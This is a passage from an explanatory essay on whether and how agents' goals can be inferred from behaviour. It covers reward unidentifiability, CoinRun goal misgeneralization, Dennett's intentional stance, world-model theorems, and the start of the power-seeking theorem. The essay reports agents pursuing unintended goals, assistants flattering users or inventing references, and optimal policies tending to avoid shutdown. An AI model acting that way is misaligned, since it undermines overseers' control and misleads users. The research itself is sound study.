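- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else, as with the twitching robot.
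- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three contain hardly anything more.

Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that is almost as simple and fits the behaviour equally well. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so planner −p with reward −R gives the same policy as planner p with reward R. The grid agent of Arghal and colleagues may want to reach the goal and choose its moves well, or it may want to stay away and choose its moves about as badly as it can. Choosing the shorter program barely separates these explanations, because two minus signs add almost nothing to its length. Watching the agent on more grids cannot separate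 them either, because both predict the same moves on every grid.

People still judge each other's aims constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these did not come from observation alone. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A simple game-playing agent may have fewer such quirks, so the conjecture is less certain to apply to it.

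In practice, engineers choose a planner in advance, often one that assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the agent usually takes good actions and its mistakes are random. This assumption leads to wrong inferences when the mistakes are systematic. For example, an observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the grid agent collects useless keys because it values them, even if the habit came only from a learned association, which would belong to the planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses how far an agent's real decision rule can differ from the assumed one before the inferred reward becomes wrong. The same question arises for the utility functions that researchers now fit to language models' choices.

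### CoinRun and prediction in new environments

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned its reward for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "it goes for the coin" and "it goes to the right-hand end" predicted the same behaviour. The experimenters then put the coin in random places, so that the two descriptions predicted different behaviour. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It missed the coin less often if the experimenters had also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

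CoinRun agents are small networks trained on a single game, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often present-day language-model agents would fail in this way. It does show that a trained agent can keep its skills in a new environment but stop serving the goal its training rewarded. Moving the coin also didn't distinguish some goals from each other, such as "reach the right-hand end" and "keep moving right", because they still led to the same behaviour.

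In a later theoretical paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an observer could predict before seeing the new environment. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model of cause and effect, that the observer knows its utility function, and that the agent's beliefs about its actions are correct in the training environment.

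Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and two of them have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment 0 works for two of the five kinds and treatment 1 for three. A hospital then uses the AI for people who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Nothing changes for the two kinds of patient who already had it. Nobody has seen how the treatments work in the other three at this blood pressure, so the AI could believe either of two models that agree completely about the training environment:

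| Situation | Success of treatment 0 | Success of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The observed behaviour implies that the advantage the AI sees in treatment 1 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, rather than anywhere from −1 to 1. But this range includes both positive and negative values, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

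Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a known change of this kind. This is more likely to be possible if the condition the change imposes was already common in training. Observing an agent that has mastered several environments also narrows the range of actions it might take. An observer who knows only that something has changed, with no information about how, can't rule out any action.

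An agent like the one in CoinRun may have learned a proxy for the intended utility, which adds further uncertainty. Suppose the medical AI has its own notion of health, which is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the official measure shows that a patient is healthy. The range then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. Without a known link between the proxy and the official measure, behaviour in training gives no information about the new choice.

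### Restricting what the utility may depend on

The claim that an agent maximises some utility function becomes informative again if the allowed functions rule out some behaviour. One way is to let utility depend only on the current state of the world, not on the agent's actions or history. This excludes the twitching robot's function, which scores sequences rather than single states.

Suppose an agent circles through three rooms, although it could stay in any of them. If each room gives a fixed reward per step, the agent would do at least as well by stopping in the best room when it got there. Circling can therefore be optimal only if all three rooms give the same reward. So if the agent is optimising such a reward at all, it does not prefer any of the rooms.

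The restriction depends on what the observer counts as part of the state. If the state includes a record of every past move, each history ends in a different state, and a trivial utility function again fits any behaviour. Flint's definition of an optimising system had a similar weakness, since an observer could add irrelevant variables. The restriction also excludes some ordinary aims, such as keeping a promise, whose value depends on what happened earlier. Nor does it help an observer tell which of two goals an agent has when both are about states, such as being at the coin and being at the right-hand end in CoinRun.

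### Penalising complexity

A trivial utility function has to contain the behaviour that it describes, so an observer can discourage such functions by charging for length. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* description names a goal and works out the actions that serve it. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, then computes

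P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. In the most general version, the averages give a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. A hundred random moves in four directions take 200 bits to list, so a utility function that merely contains the list gets a weight of at most 2^−200. It has no advantage over a device description that contains the same list.

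Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared two descriptions of the triangle. A device would choose its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, while an agent would head for one of the balloons and make random errors at some unknown rate. When the experimenters moved the triangle in circles for 25 steps, the comparison favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When they moved it straight to a balloon, it favoured an agent by about 940 to one. Even a route of 66 steps to a balloon only 36 steps away favoured an agent, by nearly 100,000 to one, because that balloon was hard to reach. Because the method allows only these two descriptions, it gave a 92% probability that a hundred random moves came from a device, although neither description fitted them well.

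The result depends on which agents the observer considers. On one route, the triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. Treating it as a device explained this better than treating it as an agent with a fixed goal, but treating it as an agent worked far better once the experimenters allowed occasional changes of goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their probability subjective. They also avoid the problem of opposite planners by assuming that every candidate goal is to reach a balloon, never to avoid one. A newer measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, also scores how well a utility function predicts actions.

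A high probability that a system is an agent does not show how the system works. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, which can play the board game Go well without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a very long list of numerical weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. An observer would therefore do well to treat the network as an agent, even though it is purely reactive.

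### Varying the environment

Goals that produce the same behaviour in one environment may produce different behaviour in another, as happened when the experimenters moved the coin. Amin and Singh let the observer design environments to distinguish between such goals. Suppose the agent's best state has a reward of 1 and its worst a reward of 0, and the observer wants to know the reward of a third state. The observer gives the agent a choice of two doors. One leads to the third state for certain, and the other leads to the best state with probability 1/2 and otherwise to the worst. If the agent takes the gamble, the third state is worth at most 1/2, and the observer can next offer a gamble with probability 1/4. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices locate the reward to within 1/1,024. The procedure resembles the way an observer finds utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

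Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can arrange any transitions between a fixed set of states can recover the reward function as fully as possible with only a logarithmic number of experiments. If the observer must choose from a limited set of environments, picking the most informative one each time works nearly as well as the best possible selection.

The units, the starting point and the zero reward remain undetermined, but the proof's assumptions matter more. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment. Only this assumption rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite explanation, a reversed reward with a reversed planner, which would fit every experiment equally well. The proof also assumes that the reward stays the same throughout. This is hard to guarantee for a language-model agent, because each new environment gives the model new text, which may change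 its goal. If the agent then behaves differently, the observer may have learned more about the agent's existing goal or may have changed it.

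## When an optimising model explains behaviour and when it redescribes it

A utility function that predicts an agent's choices in a new environment does more than restate its past choices, but it may still not show why the agent makes those choices. Similarly, someone could use old harbour records to predict high water fairly well without knowing that the Moon affects the tides. Some philosophers and scientists think successful prediction is enough for an optimising model to explain behaviour, while others think it needs something more and disagree about what.

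### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance is one of three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer could predict a chess computer's next move from the currents in its circuits (the physical stance), from what its program is supposed to do (the design stance), or from which move would best help it to win (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is by far the quickest and also the most likely to go wrong.

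Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looks for a position between two views that many philosophers have treated as the only options: that beliefs and goals exist as things in the head, and that they do not exist at all. He does this by asking when a pattern in some data is really there. He imagines a picture of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, except where random noise has changed the colours. Transmitting the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule "ten black, ten white" with a set of corrections often takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

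If noise flips each dot with probability p, an efficient code for the corrections needs about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. This is 73 bits when p is 0.01 and 730 when p is 0.25, so the rule is still worth having when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half of them are wrong, the corrections take all 900 bits and the pattern has gone.

Goals can compress behaviour in the same way. Dennett estimates that treating a chess opponent as someone who wants to win usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves. In a position with 35 legal moves, that leaves three or four, so recording the actual move takes about 1.8 bits instead of 5.1. If the actual move is always among those left, this saves about 130 bits over 40 moves, minus the bits needed to state the goal and the rules of chess once. By contrast, the twitching robot's utility function saves nothing, because it contains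 all ten twitches.

Treating a system as an optimiser can make its behaviour far easier to predict. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow one rule. A cell with exactly three live neighbours is on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Some arrangements of cells move across the grid like objects, and in principle someone could use them to build a computer of about ten trillion cells that plays chess. An observer who applied the rule to every cell would predict everything perfectly, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the computer was playing chess could work out its likely next move in their head, but would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

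On this view, two observers can find different patterns in the same behaviour. Dennett imagines one using a simple description with many errors and another using a complicated description with fewer. Both could make money betting on what a person will do next, although they sometimes bet differently. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which observer has found the person's real beliefs. McAllister raises a similar problem for science generally, since data contain many patterns and a scientist has to decide which are evidence of a phenomenon. Some researchers go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

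Dennett thinks an interpretation is suspect when its defender has to keep inventing odd extra beliefs to save it. He also points out that astrologers see elaborate patterns in events, but that people have got rich by selling those patterns and not by betting on them.

### The demand for an internal cause

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stricter view, on which beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in someone's behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. He thought of these structures as sentences in an inner language. On this view, an observer sees a clean internal process blurred by slips and other noise.

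Dennett replies that orderly behaviour can come from a process with no such order inside it. He made a second set of pictures by scattering dots in five hazy clusters. A program then repeatedly picked a small window at random and recoloured all the dots in it to match the majority. Fairly sharp black bars appeared, although no step drew an edge. Similarly, a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles that nothing in the bird represents.

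In an older example of Dennett's, from 1978, a programmer complains that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful to anyone who has to play against the program. Yet the code contains no instruction or sentence about early queen moves. The habit comes from many other parts working together. Dennett would say that the program has this belief, in the sense that matters for prediction, while a follower of Fodor would say that it has only a habit.

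Dennett argues that beliefs can be causes, although a realist may object that a mere pattern cannot cause anything. He gives the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign should draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning should affect the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface. Experimenters could test these predictions by varying the sign, so he considers what people believe about it a genuine cause of the crowd.

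This reply works for changes to an agent's surroundings, but it does not settle what would happen if someone changed the agent itself. The program stores no rule about the queen that a programmer could delete, so there is no obvious way to remove only the early queen moves. The dispute between Dennett and the realists therefore affects whether anyone can alter one goal inside a system without changing the rest. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests of roughly this kind, to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one.

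### What a language model wants

Dennett and Donald Davidson are both *interpretationists*. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that makes sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. Davidson combined this with his view that reasons are causes. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models. Their evidence is that models seem able to invent a name for something new and then use it to refer to that thing. The name cannot have got its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing. They argue that attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to models gives a simpler and more predictive account of this than the theory that models only pass on human meanings, as a photocopier does.

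*What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, 2025) offers an interpretationist guide to the question in its title. For an interpretationist, the answer depends on which desires best account for ChatGPT's behaviour. "It wants to help the user" predicts that behaviour much better than "It wants to predict the next word", even though prediction was the model's original training task. On a web page, a question might be followed by another question, whereas the assistant normally gives an answer. The desire to help also predicts what the assistant does in many languages and on topics the observer has never tried. It predicts less well when the assistant flatters the user or invents a reference, and the interpreter then has to decide whether to treat the failure as noise, a lack of skill or a sign of another desire.

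Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate two requirements that most theories of belief and desire combine, one of which is that the system has internal representations of the world. They think language models meet this requirement, partly because of evidence from a model that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes trained on the model's activations identified what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7%. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that when researchers changed the activations for one square from black to white, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. The representation therefore affects behaviour, as the realist's test requires.

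The other requirement is a stable disposition to act. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. Others doubt that models have intentions at all. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the text models produce has no literal meaning because models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires.

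Chalmers wants researchers to infer a system's beliefs and goals from its computations as well as its behaviour. His long-term aim is a "thought log", an automatic record of what the system believes and wants at each moment. In his example, a chess player's log would list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and might have either as a goal or as a belief about what someone else intends.

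Goals are the hardest entries to fill in. Researchers can train a probe for the Othello board because they know what is on the board, but they have no similar record of a network's actual goals. Chalmers also warns that a model's written reasoning is often an inaccurate or incomplete guide to the processes behind its answers.

In some agents a goal is easy to locate because it is written in the text given to the model. *AI Wellbeing* describes a language agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software around the model had it consider the agent's goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. A realist could test whether the written goal causes the party planning by deleting it from the description. If the planning stopped, that would show that the text was a cause of the behaviour of the agent as a whole, but not how the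 network uses it.

Chalmers has since suggested a way to avoid the argument about whether AI systems have minds. In the Simons Foundation talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretationists define a belief, except that he stipulates the definition. Congdon's example is that Claude, Anthropic's language model, seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. This description avoids the question of whether the desire is real, but it leaves open whether the quasi-desire explains the emails or only restates that Claude sent them.

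### "As if" models in economics

Economists argued about a similar question in the middle of the twentieth century. Their theory was that firms maximise profit, which means expanding production until one more unit would cost more than it brought in. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported interviews in which most businessmen said they instead set prices by adding a margin to their average cost.

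Milton Friedman defended optimising models in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a tree's leaves grow as if each had deliberately sought the position with the most sunlight, given where its neighbours are. This hypothesis predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the sunnier side. Leaves do not deliberate, but Friedman says the hypothesis is only about their density. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he could do the necessary geometry in his head.

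Friedman added a reason to expect firms to behave as if they were maximising profit. A business that stays far from maximum profit will tend to lose money and close, so most of the survivors will act like maximisers. Economists can check whether competition filters firms in this way. Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that competition removes firms that do worse than their actual rivals, which may all be far from the maximum. Survivors whose habits suit present conditions may still do badly when conditions change.

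The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a more general objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?*. A sensible used-car buyer opens the bonnet as well as taking a road test, because worn parts help predict how the car will perform on roads where it hasn't been tested. By Friedman's standard the road test should be enough, since the buyer cares only about how the car will run. Similarly, a theory's assumptions would make no difference if it had already passed every test that matters, but no theory that people still need to use has done so.

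### Levels of explanation

The vision scientist David Marr gave an influential account of how a machine can be explained both by its goals and by its parts. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he distinguished three levels at which someone can understand a machine that processes information, using a cash register as his example. At the computational level, the register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the order in which a customer presents goods should not affect the bill. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers as digits and carries from one column to the next. At the hardware level, it does this with gears or circuits. Two registers can match at the computational level and differ at the other two.

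"It optimises X" is usually a claim at the computational level. In a 2011 paper, David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue that such a claim explains nothing in neuroscience unless it connects to a mechanism. They require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between variables to correspond to causal relations between those parts.

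One of their targets is a model of finger movements. People who move both index fingers from side to side, like a pair of windscreen wipers, can do so only up to a certain speed. Beyond it they switch involuntarily to a mirror-image movement, with both fingers going inwards and then outwards. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this with a potential function, which attaches a number to each state such that the system tends to move towards lower values:

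V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ.

Here φ measures how far one finger's cycle is ahead of the other's. It is 0 for the mirror-image movement and π for the wiper movement. The function has a valley at 0, and another at π if b/a is more than 1/4. If b/a falls below 1/4 as people speed up, the valley at π disappears and the fingers switch to the mirror-image movement. The model also implies that the movement becomes less steady just before the switch, and experiments confirmed this. Kaplan and Craver nevertheless call the model a description rather than an explanation, because a, b and φ do not stand for anything in the nervous system. Their objection would also apply to the potentials that researchers have fitted to language-model agents.

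Philosophers of biology have defended explanations that leave the mechanism out. A standard case is Geoffrey Parker's work on dung flies. A male that mates for longer fertilises more of a female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another female. If mating for t minutes fertilises g(t) eggs, and finding and guarding a mate takes T minutes, he does best by maximising

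g(t) / (t + T).

At the maximum, g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T), so the male should leave when another minute of mating would fertilise fewer eggs than his average per minute. Using Parker's measurements, the model predicts a best mating time of about 41 minutes, and the flies mated for about 36. Without describing the fly's nervous system, the model also implies that matings should last longer where females are harder to find.

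Collin Rice argues in *Moving Beyond Causes* (2015) that optimising models explain by showing how the best strategy depends on constraints and trade-offs, and need not trace the causal process that led to it. Angela Potochnik agrees that an optimality explanation can leave out genetics, but argues in *Explanatory Independence and Epistemic Interdependence* (2010) that biologists may need to know some genetics to be confident in it. For example, if the fittest animals have two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring will inherit two copies of the same version, so the whole population can never have the best form. Someone who ignored the genes would wrongly predict that it could.

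Rice and Potochnik are right that a description of the fly's nerves would not explain why 36 minutes is a good time to stop, and Kaplan and Craver are also right that the equation would not show what happens if a nerve is cut. Training does for AI agents what selection does for the flies, and developers have the advantage of knowing exactly what training rewarded. They still have to show that training could reach the best policy. The CoinRun experiment showed that they must also check whether a policy with a different goal would have scored just as well.

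### Bayesian models of the mind

The same dispute arose in psychology over models that treat people as ideal reasoners. A Bayesian model starts with a *prior*, the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the evidence, and updates it by the rules of probability. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that much of this work ignored psychological mechanisms and did not measure the environment carefully. A year later, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many of the models "just-so stories", because researchers could choose the prior, the assumptions about evidence and the utility function after seeing the results, and so could usually repair a model that failed.

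A small example shows the problem. Suppose people judge a line that is 10 centimetres long to be 8. A Bayesian model might say that they average what they see with what they expected, giving a weight w to what they see:

judgement = w × actual length + (1 − w) × expected length.

An expected length of 0 with w = 0.8 fits the result exactly, as does an expected length of 6 with w = 0.5. Infinitely many other pairs also fit, so this one result can't rule any of them out. A judgement of a second line could. If that line is 20 centimetres long, the first pair predicts a judgement of 16 centimetres and the second predicts 13.

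Thomas Griffiths and three colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs*. They said Bayesian researchers do not generally claim that people are optimal. In their view, the Bayesian approach is a framework for building models, and experiments test the particular models built within it. They also denied that these models are unusually flexible compared with others in psychology.

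Researchers can remove much of the freedom in a Bayesian model by measuring the prior instead of fitting it to people's answers. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a film would last in total, given how long it had already been running. They calculated the best answers from records of real films, and the typical guess was close to them. This was impressive because the prediction could have failed. But Michael Mozer and colleagues later showed that the group's typical answer would look much the same if each person remembered only a couple of films and used a simple rule. The Bayesian model's success therefore doesn't rule out a much simpler account of what each person was doing.

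### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any optimising model:

- Does it predict data that nobody used to fit it?
- Does it imply what would change under an intervention?
- Could it have failed?
- Does it beat a simpler rival?

Friedman and Dennett both rely on prediction, and the example of the two lines shows why the predictions must be tested on new data. Fodor, Hausman, and Kaplan and Craver all want a model to stay accurate when something inside the system changes. The critics of Bayesian psychology also want a model to be able to fail and to be compared with simpler accounts. These tests apply to particular claims about a system, so one description of a thermostat or chess program can pass while another fails.

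A thermostat might turn a heater on when its sensor reads below 19 degrees and off when it reads above 21. An observer might conclude from January's temperature records that the thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees. This correctly predicts February's records, but in July the room reaches 28 because the thermostat can't cool it. Similarly, a chess program might look a few moves ahead and score each position by adding up the values of the pieces. The description "it plays to win" predicts that the program will capture an unprotected queen in a position it has never been shown. The description "it likes to bring its queen out early" might fit a hundred games against one careless opponent and then fail against a better one.

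Descriptions that imply the same behaviour in normal use can imply different behaviour after an intervention. If someone opens a window, "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" correctly implies that the heater will run for longer. If they hold a candle under the sensor, the same description implies that the room will stay warm, but the heater switches off and the room gets cold. Similarly, if someone moves an enemy knight to attack the chess program's queen, the program should respond to the threat, as "it plays to win" implies. But if a programmer changes the value of a queen from nine points to one, the program will exchange its queen for a bishop. This follows from "it looks ahead and adds up the pieces" but not from "it plays to win".

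A description can fail only if it rules something out. If a room stayed at 12 degrees with a working heater, that would refute the claim that its thermostat keeps it near 20 degrees, but no temperature could refute the claim that the thermostat keeps the room at whatever temperature the thermostat currently prefers. Similarly, if a chess program repeatedly ignored a winning move, that would count against the claim that it plays to win, unless the observer insisted that every blunder was a deep sacrifice. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) treats the desires that people ascribe to AI agents as hypotheses that can fail. For most of the agents it examined, at least one proposed desire turned out not to exist, because the agent never took the relevant action in the situations where it could have.

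To test whether an optimising model explains behaviour, we need to compare it with a good rival description. "It keeps the room near 20 degrees" predicts a heater's behaviour much better than the theory that the heater runs on a timer, since a timer would leave the room colder on frosty days. But "the heater goes on below 19 and off above 21 at the sensor" is better still, because it is about as short and also predicts that the room will get too hot in July and too cold when a candle warms the sensor. For a strong chess program, "it plays to win" is a better description than any list of positions and replies, because the list would be impossibly long. But if a beginner writes a program that always takes the most valuable piece it can and otherwise moves at random, describing that rule predicts the program's moves better than "it plays to win", and just as briefly. Orseau and colleagues formalised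 this kind of comparison by weighing agent descriptions against device descriptions.

### What a model can explain without a mechanism

An analytic model derives behaviour from a goal and a set of constraints, without describing the parts that produce it. It can explain why behaviour suits its circumstances and how it would shift if they changed, as Parker's equation does for the flies. It can also explain what different systems have in common. Strong chess programs with quite different code all recapture when they lose a piece. The reason lies in the game, so a separate account of each program's code would miss it. Chalmers similarly thinks that explaining an AI system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than explaining its goals, but may not help people understand why the system acted and may miss general patterns.

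An optimising model explains a system's behaviour, rather than matching it by coincidence, only if something has kept that behaviour close to the best available. This might be evolution, training, a designer or a search the system runs itself. The model does not identify which of these is responsible, but the difference affects how well the system will cope when its circumstances change.

An optimising model also does not explain a system's particular mistakes. "It takes a shortest route" accounts for most of the grid agent's moves, but not for its detours to collect useless keys. Even a model that fit every move would not predict what happens when Arghal and colleagues replace some of the agent's activations with those from another grid.

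## What can be proved about an agent that performs near-optimally

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour can sometimes prove other facts about it. Some theorems show that an agent that performs well must have information about how its surroundings work. Others show that, for most goals an agent might have, the best policy avoids shutdown and keeps options open. All of these theorems depend on premises that a record of good performance may not establish.

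### From good performance to a model of the world

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could simply react to what it sees. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this cannot work for an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks. They make four assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change.
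- The agent accepts goals. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve.
- The agent's policy involves no chance.

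These assumptions do not mention the agent's training, its internal structure or a utility function.

The term "world model" now has many uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Richens and colleagues mean something definite by it: a set of estimates P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that the agent's policy determines such estimates, with an error of at most

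|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy has a δ of 0.9, and the same bound requires a depth n of 901. So even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about its environment if it does this well on very long tasks.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that closes by itself, and an observer wants to know how often a push opens it. The observer gives the robot a goal that requires pushing the door ten times and can be achieved in two ways. If the robot starts by turning left, it succeeds if at most r of the pushes open the door, and if it starts by turning right, it succeeds if more than r do. The robot cannot influence whether a push opens the door, so its best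 policy is to start with the turn that is more likely to succeed.

If each of ten pushes works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore turns right when r is 6 and left when r is 7. It would switch between these two values only if the true probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. The observer needs only the robot's first move for each value of r and doesn't have to wait for the pushes.

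An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. But if δ is 0.1, it can choose the less likely result only when that result has a chance of at least 47%, so the observer still gets a range, though a wider one. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the formula above allows an error of nearly 0.005 for the same δ and n, so an agent can perform well without knowing how often such an event happens.

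Depth matters because an agent that pursues only immediate results needs much less information. It has to know which button is most likely to work, but not whether that button works 51% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the recipe in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the assumption about performance did not hold. The recipe still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This environment is far simpler than the websites and files a language-model agent works with, where nobody could list all the states.

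*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by allowing agents that choose at random and environments that they can see only in part. An agent that chooses at random still has to learn about its environment. Suppose one result at the door has a 90% chance and the other 10%. An agent with a δ of 0.2 must succeed at least 72% of the time, so it has to bet on the likelier result at least 77.5% of the time. The observer can estimate the probabilities from how often the agent makes each bet, but only if δ is below one half, and less accurately than from an agent that never randomises.

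### What the recovered model leaves open

The theorem measures an agent's success in the actual environment, so it avoids the triviality of finding a utility function to fit any behaviour. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that an observer can describe any agent with sufficiently consistent preferences as maximising expected utility according to some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer might fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. Their theorem does not apply to that agent, because random action rarely achieves a long sequence of subgoals.

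They make a similar criticism of the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the best controller does not act at random. A controller that took the same action in every state would meet that condition.

However, Richens and colleagues prove only that the information is in the policy, and they say explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table that lists an action for every history and goal would satisfy all their assumptions. An observer could work out the door's probability by comparing entries in the table, although the table never calculates or compares anything.

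It also requires an agent that can take on many different goals. The CoinRun agent's only input is the picture of the game, so nobody can give it a new goal, and the recipe, which works by varying the goal, can't be applied to it. An agent that copes with new goals may still fail in a new environment. Suppose a machine's warning light always comes on at the same moment as a fault. An agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until someone disconnects the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

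### From optimal policies to power-seeking

Other theorems concern what an agent will do when the observer does not know its goal. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single end state, or right, to a junction from which it can reach any of three end states. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there and collects that state's reward at every step. The observer treats the four rewards as independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies to the right with probability 3/4. An agent that acts optimally and cares enough about the long run goes right with the same probability. If the end state on the left is shutdown, the agent will probably avoid it, even without any special attachment to survival.

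*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version that does not need random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 9 is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements in this way when they say that *most* reward functions favour an action.

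Their definition of power is the average value of being in a state, over many possible reward functions, to an agent that acts optimally from then on. If V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already, then

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is an average over reward functions and γ again discounts later rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the end state on the left has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction on the right has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

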